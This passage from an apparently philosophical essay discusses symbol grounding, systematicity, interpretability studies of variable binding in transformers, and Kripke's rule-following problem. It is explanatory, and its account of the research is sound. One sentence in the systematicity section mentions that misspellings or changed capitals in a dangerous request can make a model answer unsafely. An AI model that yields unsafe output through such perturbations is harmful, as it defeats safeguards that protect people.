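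In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much such clues can teach an ideal learner. The learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and must use the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second procedure, without the oracle, must then be able to use these representations to tell whether two expressions are equal in any context where both are valid.

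This is possible if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is an example, since 2 + 6 is 8 in any sum. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. It then uses that string's position in the order to represent the expression. "2 + 6" and "8" get the same number because both stop at the same string, while "9" gets a different one.

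The method can fail if the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which a function checks whether a number n is less than a fixed but unknown limit M, which may be infinite. The learner has to settle on a representation of the function after finitely many queries. If every n it tried was below M, it cannot distinguish an infinite M from a finite one larger than all of them. Its representation will be the same in both cases, and for a large enough n it will give the wrong answer in one of them.

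Both results concern a perfect learner with unlimited data, but they are narrower than the debate about meaning. The positive result shows that text can be enough to learn which expressions are equal, which is part of their inferential role. Learning this does not connect the numeral 8 with eight shoes. The negative result shows that a learner who can only compare expressions fails on some languages, but a camera would not help it find M either. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code, if anything. In their model, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, whereas "the dog" in the same English sentence can refer to different dogs on different occasions.

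A more recent result includes the situation outside the text. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how often a listener who has only the utterance can recover what the speaker meant. They write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, and split the uncertainty that the utterance leaves into two parts:

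H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context. The second is what the context adds to the utterance. If there are N possible meanings, the probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(N − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the choice is right. One of their examples, taken from Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab". Suppose that, for someone who has only the word, he is equally likely to want the slab brought, moved, cut or counted. The uncertainty is then two bits, and the formula limits the listener to one correct answer in four. Someone who can see the builder holding out his arms may have no uncertainty left.

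The limit comes from the utterance itself, so more training data cannot remove it. It applies equally to a person who reads the word on a slip of paper, however well grounded that person's words are. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot often has that in its prompt. Their theorem is therefore a good reason to expect mistakes when a policy or a customer leaves something out, but it does not show that a language model's words lack reference.

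### Reference without a body

Critics of Harnad and of Bender and Koller often accept that words need a connection to the world but deny that the connection must come through the system's own senses. People refer to Napoleon and to electrons without having seen either. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer in the same way, because the words in the text it learned from have a history of being used to refer to things.

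Coelho Mollo and Millière develop a different account, which concerns a model's internal states as well as its words. They first separate five things that people call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to what it stands for.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and action.
- Relational grounding connects words with one another.
- Communicative grounding is the coordination of understanding between people in conversation.
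- Epistemic grounding connects language with stored knowledge.

They think Harnad's problem is really about referential grounding, which has two requirements. A state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected that state because it carried this information.

Language models can meet the first requirement because people who live in the world wrote their training text. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the further training, often based on human ratings, that turns a model into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers, internal states that help produce true statements survive because of how they relate to the facts. More tentatively, they argue that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict moves in a board game develop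 internal states that track the position on the board, and these states influence their predictions.

On this account, a body and a camera are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that receives images might learn only patterns among pixels. Attaching a language model to a robot does not make the model's words refer to anything new if another part of the system does all the moving.

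Harnad responded in 2023 that the causal relation that matters is the ability to recognise and handle the things one's words refer to, and that no language model has it. This restates the disagreement without showing that other causal relations are insufficient. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a summary that Coelho Mollo and Millière published, raises a better objection. Engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that it behaves successfully, and he asks how a language model is different. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents something, since they do not claim that representation brings understanding or a mind. But reference would then be so easy to achieve that it would be little help in deciding whether a system follows rules.

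Human raters reward answers they believe to be true, so training may select states that track the raters' opinions rather than the facts when the two differ. The argument is therefore strongest when raters have checked the answers or the training program can check them itself.

### Two criticisms of the problem itself

Gubelmann argues that language models don't need to solve the grounding problem because it never arose for natural language. The problem made sense for Fodor's theory that people think in an unconscious inner code. Nobody uses that code's symbols in conversation, so they must get their meaning in some other way. English words get their meaning from the norms of a community that uses them. Because of these norms, people can use "this is a dog" to make a claim about an animal, but not "tkr br drkg". A model may be able to infer the norms from the patterns they leave in text.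 Gubelmann also thinks the problem doesn't arise for a model's internal vectors unless there is good reason to treat them as symbols in an inner code.

He is probably right that an English word can have a meaning without anyone first attaching it to an object. But this shows less about the model than he suggests, because the norms of English also give meaning to a printed returns policy, and the paper does not understand it. We still need to know what a system must do with meaningful words to count as using them. His point about vectors is also conditional, since he accepts that evidence of an inner code would reopen the grounding problem.

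In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) keeps the question of reference but thinks the usual picture, in which a word refers by "hooking onto" a single object, is too simple. We cannot inspect such a hook in anyone else's mind. We judge that other people are referring to Paris from their ability to describe it, distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and carry on a conversation about it. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile.

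A language model has no memories of Paris, but people's dealings with the city have left traces in what they write. Training turns these traces into a profile of numerical relations, and the context of a sentence activates the relevant part. "The Louvre is located in" activates a different part than "the 2015 attacks in", and Paris, Texas, has a separate profile. Rhee cites research that found features for particular entities inside models as indirect evidence for this view, and concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference.

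This explains a model's correct use of a name better than a single causal chain does. It does not refute Harnad, who could agree with almost all of it and call the result borrowed meaning. Rhee also traces the grounding to human practice. They disagree mainly about whether reference that depends on other people's experience is reference at all. Anyone who says it never is would have to explain how people today can refer to Napoleon, whom they never met.

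### Mapping words onto directions and colours

If text preserves some of the structure of the world, a model might need only a few examples to connect a whole group of words to the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They represented small grid worlds as text, with a symbol marking one position, and put labelled examples in the prompt. A model might see examples of "left" but none of "right", and then have to apply "right" in a similar grid. Other tests used compass directions, and colours written as numerical red, green and blue values.

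The models ranged from 124 million to 175 billion parameters. The smaller ones did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, learned the concepts in the examples and extended the mapping to several it had not been shown. It could have done this by recalling how people usually draw maps, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the grids, which preserved the relations between the directions but changed where each one pointed. As a further control, they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed those relations. GPT-3 did much better with rotated grids than with random labels, which suggests that it was using the relations between the words.

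This is similar to Harnad's point that a small set of grounded words can support the rest. But the anchors in the experiment were text, so the model connected words to a pattern of symbols rather than to actual places or colours. Harnad could object that the model had only been given a better dictionary. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a language learned from text is no more connected to the world than arbitrary marks are. The method would probably work less well for words such as "dog" and "wolf", whose referents do not lie on a neat grid.

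Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, later argued that neural networks could be plausible models of human language understanding despite the criticism that they lack grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer models that use more than text, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines language with images and the robot's bodily states and movements. Training preserves at least some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully. This is much closer to Harnad's direct grounding than a grid of characters is, though it is still far from T3.

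### Red blocks and prime numbers

How much grounding adds to rule-following depends on the rule. For example, it differs between "put every red block in the left-hand box" and "put every card with a prime number on it in the left-hand box".

To sort the cards, a system has to recognise the numeral on each one and do some arithmetic. It can find out that 91 is not prime by dividing it by smaller numbers until 7 goes in exactly 13 times. It needs to recognise the shapes of the digits, but it doesn't have to find anything in the world called 91. Harnad himself treats mathematical computation as formal symbol manipulation whose results have meaning only for grounded users. A machine without grounding could therefore sort every card correctly.

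Manipulating the word "red" cannot show whether a particular block is red; something has to detect the colour. SHRDLU, an early language program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT, could obey commands about red blocks. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that it could do this because its code tied "red" and "block" to features of virtual objects. To sort blocks on a real table, it would have needed a further connection to those blocks.

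But someone else can identify the colour. If a person types "block 4 is red", a text-only model can conclude that block 4 belongs in the left-hand box, much as it could if the word were "prime". A blind person who asks a friend about the colours can follow the rule too. An ungrounded system cannot, however, check the report or decide for itself about a block between red and orange.

A shop's returns policy usually has some conditions that can be checked by calculation and others that depend on the state of the goods. Given the purchase date and today's date, a chatbot can work out whether 30 days have passed. If the policy also requires the shoes to be unworn, a text-only chatbot has to rely on the customer's description, while a clerk can check the soles. Grounding lets the clerk establish the facts to which the rule applies. Harnad would say that the chatbot doesn't mean anything by "30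 days", but this doesn't affect the result of its calculation.

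## Systematicity and the view that formal structure is enough

The classical computational view of the mind generalises from cases such as the chatbot's count of 30 days. It holds that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, and that these operations depend only on the symbols' form. On this view, a system follows a rule if it contains the rule as a structure of symbols and that structure produces its behaviour. It does not have to grasp the rule in any further sense. Supporters usually accept that the symbols mean something, but they deny that any step has to depend on that meaning.

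### Rules without insight

In 1936, Alan Turing described how a person calculates by rule. The person writes on squared paper, looks at only a few squares at a time, and is always in one of a limited number of states of mind. The symbols in view and the state of mind together determine the next step. Turing pointed out that the person could stop at any point, leave a note explaining how to continue, and come back later. The note replaces the state of mind. No step requires insight, so a machine that follows the same steps can do the same calculation.

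Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, extended this idea to intelligence in 1976. Their physical symbol system hypothesis, which Rosenbloom later tried to loosen, is that a large enough symbol system, suitably organised, could act intelligently, and that anything with general intelligence will prove on examination to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon regarded both claims as empirical, and researchers can now look for evidence about the second inside language models.

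In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) explains why the view is attractive as an account of rule-following. Whether someone has applied a rule of reasoning correctly depends on what their thoughts mean, so something in the head seems to understand both the thoughts and the rules. But that would be a little person, or homunculus, whose own thinking would need explaining. Haugeland points out that a chess computer avoids this problem. It follows the rules of chess and uses rules of thumb to choose good moves, and these rules partly explain what it does, yet it contains no homunculus. At the lowest level, its parts only check which token is in one place and put a token in another. Haugeland's explanation does not depend on Boden's claim that this sort of response involves a little understanding.

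The view that formal structure is enough works best for what Haugeland calls digital systems. In peg solitaire, a peg is either in a hole or not, a player can check in a few steps whether a move is legal, and the weather makes no difference. He contrasts such games with politics and courtship, in which almost anything might matter. A returns policy falls in between because the number of days allowed is definite, but whether an item counts as "worn" is not.

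### How shape-based steps preserve truth

Haugeland holds that logic and mathematics, considered only as formal systems, are as meaningless as peg solitaire. But people can interpret the symbols of logic and mathematics so that every permitted move leads from truths to further truths. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund a customer if the shoes come back within 30 days and are unworn. Let P stand for "the shoes came back within 30 days", Q for "the shoes are unworn" and R for "the customer gets a refund". The sign ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

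1. (P ∧ Q) → R (the policy)
2. P (a fact about the customer)
3. Q (another fact)
4. P ∧ Q (from lines 2 and 3)
5. R (from lines 1 and 4)

Line 4 uses the rule "given any two lines X and Y, write X ∧ Y". Line 5 uses the rule "given X → Y and X, write Y".

Both rules depend only on the shape of the formulas, yet they preserve truth. X ∧ Y is true whenever X and Y are both true, so line 4 cannot be false if lines 2 and 3 are true. X → Y is false only when X is true and Y is false, so if X → Y and X are both true, Y must be true. This holds whatever P, Q and R stand for, so the same five lines could be about the safety of a bridge. Haugeland's motto for such systems is that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself.

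The motto holds only if somebody chose the rules with the semantics in mind. The rule "Given X → Y and Y, write X" is just as formal, but it would let the shop conclude from a refund that the shoes were unworn, when the manager may have given the refund as a favour. The proof also uses lines 2 and 3 as premises, so someone still has to check them, for instance by looking at the soles of the shoes.

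### The argument from systematicity

Line 5 of the proof depends on line 4 reappearing as a part of line 1. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn use this kind of structure to argue that the mind is not a neural network, or at least that the network does not explain thought. They accept that networks represent things but object to the form of the representations. In a classical system, the representation of "John loves Mary" contains a symbol for John, one for Mary and one for loving, in a definite arrangement, and the system's operations respond to that arrangement. A network can represent the same fact with a pattern of activity that has no such parts.

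Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the observation that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Nobody has what they call a punctate mind, which could understand one but not the other. In this sense, thought is systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn also appealed to productivity, the ability to think an unlimited number of new thoughts. But nobody has displayed an unlimited ability, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains that the argument from systematicity is stronger because it doesn't have to assume one.

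Classical structure explains the observation easily. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, write the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c). A system that builds this formula from its parts can build I(b, a, c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", in the same way. It can also replace a with a variable to infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and the same step works for any other names. A network that can represent the first sentence need not be able to represent the second or draw the corresponding inferences.

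Fodor and Pylyshyn want an explanation of why punctate minds don't exist. They don't claim that networks are unable to behave systematically, but a perfect test score doesn't provide that explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stored the four in a list would use the language perfectly. But a list could just as well have had three entries, so the list would not explain why every speaker of the language has all four.

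They allowed that the brain may be a network, but only as the hardware that runs a classical system, much as transistors run a word processor. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of thought, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to it.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that the classical explanation also has a gap, because a system can have compositional structure without being systematic. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his example of a Turing machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program could allow it to write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John", even though both strings have the same parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer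 that such a machine needs an extra restriction on which names can go where, while an ordinary classical system is systematic by default.

That seems a fair answer, but it weakens the argument. The classical view's advantage is now that it needs fewer special assumptions, and a network could have the same advantage if training made systematic solutions the easiest to find.

### Smolensky's reply

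The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky agreed that systematicity needs an explanation, and tried to give networks a structure that could explain it. In his proposal, a network has one vector for each thing (a "filler") and one for each role that a thing can play. To bind a filler to a role, the network takes the tensor product of their vectors, which means multiplying every number in the first by every number in the second. It then adds the results for all the roles.

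A toy version needs only two numbers per vector. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1).

- John as lover is (1, 1, 1, 1) and Mary as loved one is (1, −1, −1, 1). Their sum, "John loves Mary", is (2, 0, 0, 2).
- Mary as lover is (1, 1, −1, −1) and John as loved one is (1, −1, 1, −1). Their sum, "Mary loves John", is (2, 0, 0, −2).

The two sentences get different vectors, and the network can recover who does the loving. It adds the first two numbers and halves the result, then does the same with the last two. From (2, 0, 0, 2) this gives (1, 1), the vector for John, and from (2, 0, 0, −2) it gives (1, −1), the vector for Mary.

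Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990. In a classical formula, the symbol for John is physically present whenever the formula is, so it can affect what happens next. The vector (2, 0, 0, 2) contains no such symbol, and although one can calculate the vector for John from it, in their view something that is only recoverable does not cause anything. They added that networks do not have to use tensor products, so a punctate network is as possible as a systematic one.

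The first objection is weaker than it looks. If a network changes the sign of the second and fourth numbers, (2, 0, 0, 2), which represents "John loves Mary", becomes (2, 0, 0, −2), which represents "Mary loves John". The same operation swaps lover and loved one for any two fillers, without extracting either first. So a process can respond to structure even if the parts are not separately present. The second objection is harder to answer. Smolensky built the roles in by design, and Goodale and Mascarenhas think every successful explanation of systematicity in networks so far has needed strong constraints of this kind.

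### Testing networks on new combinations

For thirty years, much of this debate relied on thought experiments about what people can obviously do. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), the psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni turned one of them into a large test called SCAN. They generated 20,910 commands from a vocabulary of 13 words. A network had to translate each command into actions, so that "jump thrice" became JUMP JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were then the usual kind for language, on some of the commands and tested them on the others.

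When the test commands were a random fifth of the total, the best network got 99.8 per cent of them right. When the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8 per cent. In a third version, training included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network then got 1.2 per cent of the new commands with "jump" right, such as "jump twice".

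In the same experiment with "turn left", the networks scored 90.3 per cent. Turning left is also part of the correct response to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had already produced that action in many contexts. Still, one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". That is close to the punctate mind that Fodor and Pylyshyn said no person has.

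Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported a much better result with an ordinary transformer of about 1.4 million parameters and a different training method. They trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one task, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous circle three times", so the answer to "dax fep" was three red circles. The words had other meanings in the next task, so memorising them did not help, and the network had to learn to infer each grammar from the examples provided.

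Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who answered 80.7 per cent of the questions correctly. The network scored 82.4 per cent when it sampled its answers, and 100 per cent in its best run when it always gave its most probable answer. This training also reduced the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent, but it did not help with SCAN's longer sequences, all of which the network got wrong.

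Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree, partly because the challenge was to explain systematicity and partly because of how the network performed in their own tests. They gave the best-performing published network the same study examples but 100 new questions. It answered 51 correctly regardless of which word stood for which colour, and 25 it never answered correctly. On one type of question, it was right 62 per cent of the time if the word it had seen only in isolation meant green, but 16 per cent if it meant yellow. Its training had covered rules that produced between two and eight circles, and it could not learn to repeat something once or nine times. When they retrained the network without rules of length four, it could not reliably apply those rules, although it had practised with shorter and longer ones.

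These failures are good evidence that this network had not become systematic in general. It had become systematic about tasks like those it had practised, and Lake and Baroni themselves say that it does not automatically handle forms of generalisation it has not practised. The failures are weaker evidence about language models, which are much larger and have far more varied training. GPT-4 got 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, but that was in 2023, several generations of models ago.

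### Whether natural language is the right test

All of these tests assume that a competent speaker applies the same rule to every word of the right type. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, think this assumption is wrong for natural language. They describe a language as a network of hundreds of thousands of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. Many constructions have slots, but a slot can limit which words go into it and change how people interpret them. For example, the construction in "three rest stops ago" makes listeners treat rest stops as a measure of time.

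A word's meaning can depend on the words it is combined with. To think twice is to hesitate, and "going twice" brings an auction to mind, although someone who learns the verb "dax" supposedly knows at once what "dax twice" means. Similarly, green tea is more yellow than green. Even the standard example of systematicity is less uniform with other nouns, because "love" means something different in "mosquitoes love the girl" than in "the girl loves mosquitoes". A model that doesn't treat every combination alike may therefore be more like a human speaker than one that does. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed for idioms and for words whose meaning changes with context, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) notes, but they treated these as exceptions.

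Weissweiler and colleagues are convincing about what it takes to speak English. Following a stated rule is a different ability, and they agree that rules with variables are crucial in mathematics, logic and programming. The meanings of the words in a policy such as "at most two returns a year" depend on many constructions. But once a clerk has settled what the policy means, it should apply in the same way to customers called Bill and Claire. So a low score on SCAN is poor evidence that a network lacks human-like language, but it is still evidence that the network could not extend a rule to a new case.

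People are not perfectly systematic either. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. They find the evidence much more positive for large models than for small ones. Large models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. But a spelling mistake or a change of capitals in a dangerous request can still lead a model to give an unsafe answer.

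Classicists usually explain human lapses by distinguishing competence from performance. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of someone who stumbles over a sentence about Bill because of an unpleasant experience with a person of that name, but who still has the general ability. One could excuse a network's mistakes in the same way. Behaviour alone often won't show whether the excuse is justified, so it helps to examine the network's internal workings.

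### Looking for variables inside networks

A transformer divides its self-attention among many "heads", which move information between positions in the text. Researchers can record a head's activity while the model processes one prompt and copy that activity into the model while it processes another. If the answer changes in the way they predicted, the copied activity carried information that the answer depends on. This is better evidence than finding that some activity correlates with a rule.

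Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to the open model Llama3-70B. They showed it two examples of a pattern made of random words, either ABA ("lamp river lamp") or ABB ("lamp river river"), and asked it to complete a third. It was right 95 per cent of the time. Because the words were random, it could not have relied on associations between them.

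Yang and colleagues proposed that the model does this in three stages. Heads in the early layers label words by the role they play, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers then find the word with that role in the unfinished example.

To test the first two stages, they used pairs of prompts that follow different rules but have the same correct next word. For example, one prompt follows ABA and ends with "stone apple", while the other follows ABB and ends with "apple stone", so the correct next word in both is "stone". They copied the activity of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. Copying a head that carried the word itself would leave the answer at "stone", whereas copying one that carried the role, in effect "repeat the second word", would push the answer towards "apple", which is wrong in both prompts. A fairly small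 number of early and middle heads pushed the answer towards "apple".

They also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effect. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the least relevant heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them to cause the same drop.

Together, the two experiments show that the model's answers on this task depend on something very like variables. These variables are not perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads also kept some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues call the mechanism approximate. The model inferred the pattern from examples, so the experiments do not show that it uses the same heads when given a rule in a sentence.

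To apply a rule, a system often has to keep track of which value belongs to which variable, which researchers call binding. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs of 17 lines. In a shortened example, the lines might be b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the network has to give the value of z. It must go from z to q to b to 8 and ignore assignments outside that chain. At first the network learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned that the answer was often in the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56 per cent. Later in training, its accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9 per cent.

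To see how the final network found the answer, Wu and colleagues ran a program again with a different starting number, such as b = 3. They copied the activity at one position from this run into the original run and checked whether the answer changed from 8 to 3. It changed when they copied activity at the positions that link b, q and z, and the position that had this effect moved along the chain in successive layers. So the network had learned to pass a value from variable to variable, although nobody had built in a mechanism for this. It had also kept its earlier shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, the number often went straight to the end of the program without following the chain. A network that is almost always right can therefore use a general method for some programs and a rule of thumb for others.

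Language models may combine methods in a similar way. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways a model given "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam" could work out what Bob loves. It could use position, taking the food from the second pair because Bob is in that pair. It could look for the pair that contains "Bob". Or it could use a pointer that comes from "jam" and leads back to it. A programmer would recognise only the second method as an ordinary lookup. Earlier research had mostly found the first, and the paper investigates how that method fails as the number of pairs grows.

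In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns to investigate why such mechanisms develop. They averaged a network's activity at the third word separately over many ABA and many ABB examples, then used the difference between the two averages to replace one role with the other while keeping the words the same. The "flip rate" is the proportion of prompts for which this made the network give the other rule's answer.

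More varied training data raised the flip rate. It was close to zero with 200 training examples and 100 per cent with 100,000. Networks trained on two rules and only 100 different words could complete new examples correctly, but their flip rate was 5 per cent. When Li and Webb trained networks on ten rules with the same number of words, the rate rose to 95 per cent.

In another experiment, some words appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B, and the test swapped their roles. Networks trained on a small vocabulary in which every word had a fixed role did well until the swap and then failed. Networks trained on a large vocabulary handled the swap. The design of the network mattered much less, and even a plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent.

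These results help distinguish following a rule from acting in accord with it. A network that has learned which words usually go in which role acts in accord with the ABA rule as long as the words keep their usual roles. If changing only the role changes the answer, the network is responding to something that corresponds to the rule itself. However, the networks in this study were small and reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. The small networks developed heads that label roles, but they applied the rule to new words by a different method from Llama's.

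### What the findings mean for the classical view

Newell and Simon predicted that anything intelligent would turn out, when examined, to be a symbol system. The discovery of variable-like roles inside Llama3-70B, which nobody designed as a symbol system, gives their prediction some support. Yang and colleagues see their results as vindicating the old claim that human-like reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, and as evidence against the claim that symbol processing must be innate.

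The support is limited because the structure researchers have found in networks is not much like the proof about the refund. In the proof, P is the same symbol wherever it occurs and nothing else about it matters, whereas in the networks, roles retain traces of particular words and general methods coexist with shortcuts. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbolic systems describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve, while the process that solves it may only approximate them. This fits the evidence better than either side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, because the networks have structure but don't faithfully implement a classical system.

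Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's architecture does not guarantee systematicity. Li and Webb got systematic and unsystematic behaviour from the same architecture by changing the data. But their result also suggests an explanation for the absence of punctate minds that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not consider in 1988. Varied experience may reliably produce systematic solutions, and everyone who learns a language may have varied enough experience. It is too early to say whether this is true of people. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large models train on trillions.

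None of the experiments bears on grounding. The ABA patterns consisted of random words, and a network could apply them equally well if none of its words referred to anything. A model that binds "the customer" to "Claire" throughout a conversation has kept track of two expressions, whether or not either refers to a woman for the model.

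## Wittgenstein, Kripke and the view that rules need a practice of correction

The experiments with ABA patterns measured networks against a rule that the researchers had chosen in advance. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked the more basic question of what makes it true that anyone, even a person, is following one rule and not another that would have given the same results so far. He found the problem in the *Philosophical Investigations*, though he warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version. The solution he drew from Wittgenstein appeals to a community whose members correct one another, and it has led some philosophers to think that neither formal structure nor grounding is enough for following a rule.

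### Plus and quus

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so some limit of this kind always exists. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her earlier sums fit both functions. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that her memory is perfect. He asks which function her word "plus" stands for, and what fact about her settles it. Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant a function other than addition wild, but if it is false, something should make it false.

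A satisfactory answer has to meet two demands. It must fix the right extension, selecting addition over every function that differs from it anywhere, even for numbers she will never meet. It must also explain why, given what she means, she *ought* to say 125, and not merely why she will. Most philosophers accept the first demand, but the second is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of it. Some think that meaning something by a word creates obligations, others that it need only give the speaker a justification, and others that meaning is not normative at all.

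The problem also arises outside arithmetic. If a clerk has applied "Customers may return shoes within 30 days" to several hundred customers, the clerk's decisions also fit a rule that makes an exception for the next customer.

### A further rule, a disposition and a machine

She might reply that she learned a method. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles and then y marbles, combines the heaps and counts all the marbles. But she has also used the word "count" only a finite number of times. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives a different result for large heaps. Any rule she cites to interpret "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

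Kripke has three objections to the reply that she means addition because she is disposed to answer with the sum. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she is adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing some other function. Finally, describing how she is disposed to answer doesn't show how she should answer, which is what the sceptic asked.

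A machine's outputs may not settle which function it computes, even though its workings are open to inspection. Kripke discussed machines as a possible answer in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs from a transcript. Let "nultiplication" be the function that gives the product of numbers below some enormous limit and zero for the rest. Because every physical machine has limited storage and eventually breaks down, its actual outputs may fit multiplication and nultiplication equally well.

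Whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program it is supposed to be running, because the same output can be a fault in a multiplier and correct in a nultiplier. So we cannot show that a machine is a multiplier by saying that it would always give the product if it did not malfunction. With ordinary machines, the designer's intentions determine which program is the right one. Those intentions do not help with a machine that fell from the sky or a brain that evolved, and the sceptic wanted intentions of that kind explained in any case. A stored program is still a physical cause of what a computer does, as the comparison with Searle's falling stone showed, but Kripke argues that this cause does not determine which function the computer is computing.

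### Three replies to the sceptic

Some philosophers try to improve the appeal to dispositions. Simon Blackburn points out that even a glass has endless dispositions, such as to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before getting there. A person might likewise be disposed to give the sum of numbers she will never reach. Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, says he once found this convincing but now thinks the cases differ. The glass could break on a distant star without any change in its nature, whereas a person who could take in numbers of any length would not be a human being. She might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

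Jared Warren's more recent version counts only normal situations, in which the person is not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired, and requires her proportion of wrong answers to shrink towards zero as she answers more questions. The sceptic can reply that if she means quus, she is reliably making mistakes when she gives the sums of large numbers. To rule this out, Warren would have to include in his description of a normal situation that she means addition, which is what the description was supposed to help explain. David Lewis argued instead that addition is a more natural function to mean, because quus requires doing something different with large numbers. This may be the best reductive answer to the first demand, although Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. It is a weaker answer to the second, since people know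 what they mean without first comparing how natural the candidates are.

Non-reductionists hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact about a person and needs no explanation in other terms. Kripke called this desperate, because it seems mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many cases and how the person could know directly that they are in it. But ordinary intentions already seem to do this, since an intention to answer every email covers emails that nobody has written yet. Boghossian thinks Kripke finds such states strange but never shows what is wrong with them. John McDowell blames the puzzle on the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind must be interpreted before it can determine which answers are correct. These seem to be good replies in the case of people, but they are less useful for deciding whether a machine follows a rule, because they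 do not specify what would count as evidence that it is in the same basic state.

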